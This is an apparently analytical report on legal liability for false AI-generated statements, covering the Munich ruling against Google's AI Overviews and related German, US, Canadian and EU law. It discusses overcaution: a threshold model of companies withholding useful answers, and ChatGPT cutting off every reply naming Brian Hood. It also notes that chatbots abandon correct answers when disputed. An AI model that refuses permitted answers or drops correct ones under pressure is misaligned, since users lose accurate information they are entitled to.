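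The argument about the missing remedy is strongest for invented claims and weaker when an AI system accurately repeats a false page, because the victim can pursue the page's author. But the court also held Google responsible for some claims that may have come from customer reviews, because Google's system had reworded them and presented them as its own.

The ruling does not clearly require Google to check every overview before showing it. The judges did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers in this case had complained. They did reject the idea that Google has to act only on obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the finding that the statements were Google's own.

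### Why the links were no defence

At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not normally free a company from liability for what it publishes. German press law already protects people against false front-page headlines, because some readers never turn to the article inside. An AI Overview is likewise a complete statement, and the ones in this case contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

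The source-link experiments described earlier support the court's view of how people read. Because the judges mentioned that nothing hinted at unreliability, a company could still argue that a prominent warning would have changed the result.

### The order and Google's reply

The injunction bans eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. For each violation, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or instead have its managers detained for up to six months. The order is not limited to Germany. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers did not seek damages in these proceedings.

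The publishers lost on two points. One was a claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector. The judges did not consider this claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. The other was a statement that did not appear in the overviews, although readers might have inferred it.

*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports Google's response that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate and that people can "dig deeper and verify". *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes a later statement in which Google calls the errors "specific and narrow" and says it plans to appeal. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* also reports only a plan to appeal, although its headline suggests that the appeal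 had begun. No outcome of an appeal has been reported.

### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court, LG Berlin II (2026), ruled for Google in a case about AI summaries. A perfume company had objected to summaries that listed cheaper imitations of its scents. The judges found that Google had not used the perfume brands in its own commercial communication, which is required for trade mark infringement, and had only provided the technical means of presenting other people's content.

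The Berlin decision conflicts with the Munich court's view of who is responsible for the text, but the Berlin case was not about a false statement. The perfume company also said it was not suing over a failure to act on a complaint, a factor that had been important in Munich. A court could therefore follow both decisions by treating Google as responsible for false claims about a company but not as a user of every brand its summaries mention.

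Other German courts have moved closer to Munich's position. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm based on different areas of law. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false overview, but rejected the claim because the overview in that case was not false. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Preliminary injunction cases such as Munich's can't reach that court, so the Hamm case may give it an earlier chance to set a nationwide rule.

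### When a warning protects the company

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, a warning helped OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. ChatGPT had also replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. The journalist doubted the summary, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it.

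The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, finding that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's own doubts. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no right to damages. Any one of these findings would have been enough for OpenAI to win, so the case does not establish that a disclaimer is always sufficient.

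In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, given on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel.

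Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that a customer has no reason to assume that one part of the airline's website is more reliable than another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.

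| | Walters v. OpenAI | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Munich publishers v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the false answer | A journalist who doubted it | A customer who relied on it | People searching for the publisher |
| What the claimant wanted | Damages for harm to his reputation | The fare reduction | An order to stop the claims |
| Warning or means of checking | Repeated warnings | A link to the correct policy | Links to sources |
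| Did it protect the company? | Yes, together with other reasons | No | No |

These differences partly reflect what each claimant had to prove. Walters had to show fault, whereas German law allows an order against a false statement without proof of fault. The readers' situations also differed, since the journalist could compare ChatGPT's answer with the real lawsuit, while Moffatt relied on the airline to know its own rules.

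If courts excused every company that displayed a warning, companies could easily avoid liability. The experiments described earlier found little sign that standing disclaimers make people check answers, so the number of errors might hardly change. Under a better rule, courts would ask whether the warning made readers less likely to rely on that kind of answer when it was wrong.

### American cases against Google and OpenAI

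Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 after Google's AI generated a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The case could test a point that *Walters* left open, because Wolf River says it lost customers over the claim. Wolf River may also have less to prove than a public figure would, because American law generally makes defamation cases easier for private individuals and businesses to win. PPC Land's June 2026 survey of similar disputes gave no outcome for the case.

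Several US states have also sued OpenAI over medical advice, among other matters. A state can act on behalf of many residents, so these suits could address losses too small or too widely spread for individuals to pursue. They could therefore raise the share *q* for errors that private lawsuits miss. The states' claims are still allegations, and the courts would have to decide whether particular medical answers broke the law.

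### Correcting personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people another way to challenge false answers about themselves. Organisations must keep personal data accurate, and people have the right to get wrong data corrected or, in some cases, deleted. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

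In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI under these rules on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer about him, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

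This dispute shows that a right to correction fits language models poorly. A company can correct a birthday in a database by changing one entry, whereas a model may produce the wrong date without having stored any date for that person. The filters and better sources described in the previous section can correct what users see, but regulators would have to decide whether that is enough to satisfy the right.

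The GDPR right covers only personal data. The Munich judges did not apply the GDPR because the publishers were companies, and the right would not help a voter who received the wrong deadline.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act are mostly about telling people that they are dealing with AI.

| Who has the duty | What they have to do |
|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious |
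| Provider of a system that generates content | Mark its output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect |
| Organisation publishing AI-generated text to inform people on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated the text |

The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time to add the marks that software can detect.

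None of these duties requires an answer to be true. A chatbot could give a voter the wrong registration deadline and still comply, as long as the voter knew it was a chatbot. The duty on published text may be more useful, because it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This gives publishers a reason to review AI drafts, although reviewers may still miss errors.

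Grünecker argues that an EU code of practice on these duties supports the Berlin court's approach, because it focuses on transparency and risk management and does not treat every output as the provider's own statement. This is weak support, because rules about labelling don't settle who should be liable for a false statement, and the Munich judges noted that the Act leaves people's other legal remedies in place.

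### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly covers software and AI systems. A substantial update can bring an older system under the new rules.

| Covered | Not covered |
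|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely financial loss |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Damage to reputation or privacy |
| Damage to property, unless used only for work | Lost votes and other harm outside the listed kinds |
| Loss or corruption of data not used for work | Free open-source software supplied outside a business |

The Directive would not have helped the Munich publishers, Walters or Moffatt, because none of them claimed a harm it covers. It is more relevant to someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug after asking a chatbot. That person could ask the court to make the company disclose evidence. A court can also presume that the product was defective if a defect is likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons.

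But the Directive's introductory text says that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

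A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. The injured person could reply that the software is the product and that its design made false medical answers likely. The injured person's argument seems stronger for a chatbot sold for medical use, because correct answers are part of its function. Courts have not settled the question, so the Directive may not cover even the most dangerous false answers.

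### Whether liability removes useful answers

Liability can also make a company too cautious, because the company loses money when an answer is wrong but receives only part of the benefit when it is right. By the threshold rule from the section on declining, a company that earns *b* from a correct answer and expects to pay *e* for a wrong one profits from answering only if the probability of being correct is above

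*e*/(*b* + *e*).

Suppose a wrong answer does $1 of harm, the company pays for all of it, and a correct answer is worth 50 cents to the user but earns the company one cent. Answering benefits users on average if the chance of being right is above 67%, but the company gains only if it is above 99%. The company would therefore withhold many answers that would do more good than harm on average. When *q* is low, the company pays for little of the harm and would give some answers that do more harm than good on average. The same law can therefore make a company too cautious about named businesses and too careless about election deadlines.

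Grünecker warns that broad liability could encourage "overly restrictive content moderation", but gives no figures. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI search impossible, but the judges noted that Google had not backed this up.

The judgment contains a better argument for caution. Google had presented customer reviews complaining about missing deliveries, payment demands and poor service. The judges held that unverified reviews did not prove the overviews' claims, and banned claims that the publishers demanded payment twice or could not be reached by phone. This protects businesses from false accusations, but a company that has to prove every complaint might also leave out accurate warnings about dishonest sellers. It could reduce this risk by reporting that some customers complain, with links to the reviews, instead of presenting their complaints as facts, though that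 wording might not protect it in every case.

One restriction on ChatGPT went too far. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off replies containing his name or several others. The threat probably led to the block on Hood's name, though OpenAI did not confirm this. The block would have prevented false claims about him, but also correct answers about him and anyone else with the same name.

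If the company had to act only after a complaint, it would have less incentive to withhold answers, because it would not have to pay for unreported errors. But most errors would remain in place. If one in a thousand of the hypothetical service's 50,000 daily errors led to a complaint, staff would receive 50 valid complaints a day. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 25 hours. Correcting all 50 errors would leave 49,950 of that day's errors in place, although it would also prevent some repeats.

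### Whether a ruling has changed a product

Google had changed the disputed overviews before the Munich judgment, so the ruling could not have prompted the change, though the lawyer's complaint may have. Google attributed it to an update through machine learning. By the time of the judgment, a search for the publisher and the word for a scam produced a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judges still issued the order, because Google had not promised to pay a penalty if the false statements reappeared and could not rule out a repetition.

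A later case suggests that the Munich ruling did not quickly improve how Google handles complaints. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who learned on August 28, 2026, three months after the ruling, that Google's AI Mode was attributing another former professor's criminal conviction to him. He complained the same day, but Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on September 15 also failed, and similar texts appeared when he searched again using different words.

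On September 24, the Aachen Regional Court banned three versions of the claim, relying expressly on the Munich court's reasoning. Even under a fast procedure, the order came 27 days after the doctor discovered the claim.

According to Pfitzer, the judges thought Google could easily have found the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That check would be unreliable, because chatbots often change correct answers when someone disputes them. Comparing the claim with the cited pages, as the Munich judges suggested, is a better method.

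The Aachen case is only one complaint, and Google may have handled others differently. Google also rejected the Munich ruling and said it would appeal, so it might have been waiting for a higher court to rule before changing its procedures. But neither case provides evidence that a court order improved Google's answers about anyone other than the people who sued.

An outside group could test whether a major judgment in Germany has a wider effect by searching for several hundred businesses there and in countries without such a ruling, adding a word such as "scam" to each search. It would need to run the same searches before and after the judgment and check the answers against reliable records. If false accusations fell faster in Germany, the judgment would be a likely cause. The group should also count how many accurate warnings disappeared, since a company could reduce false accusations by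 refusing to answer such questions.
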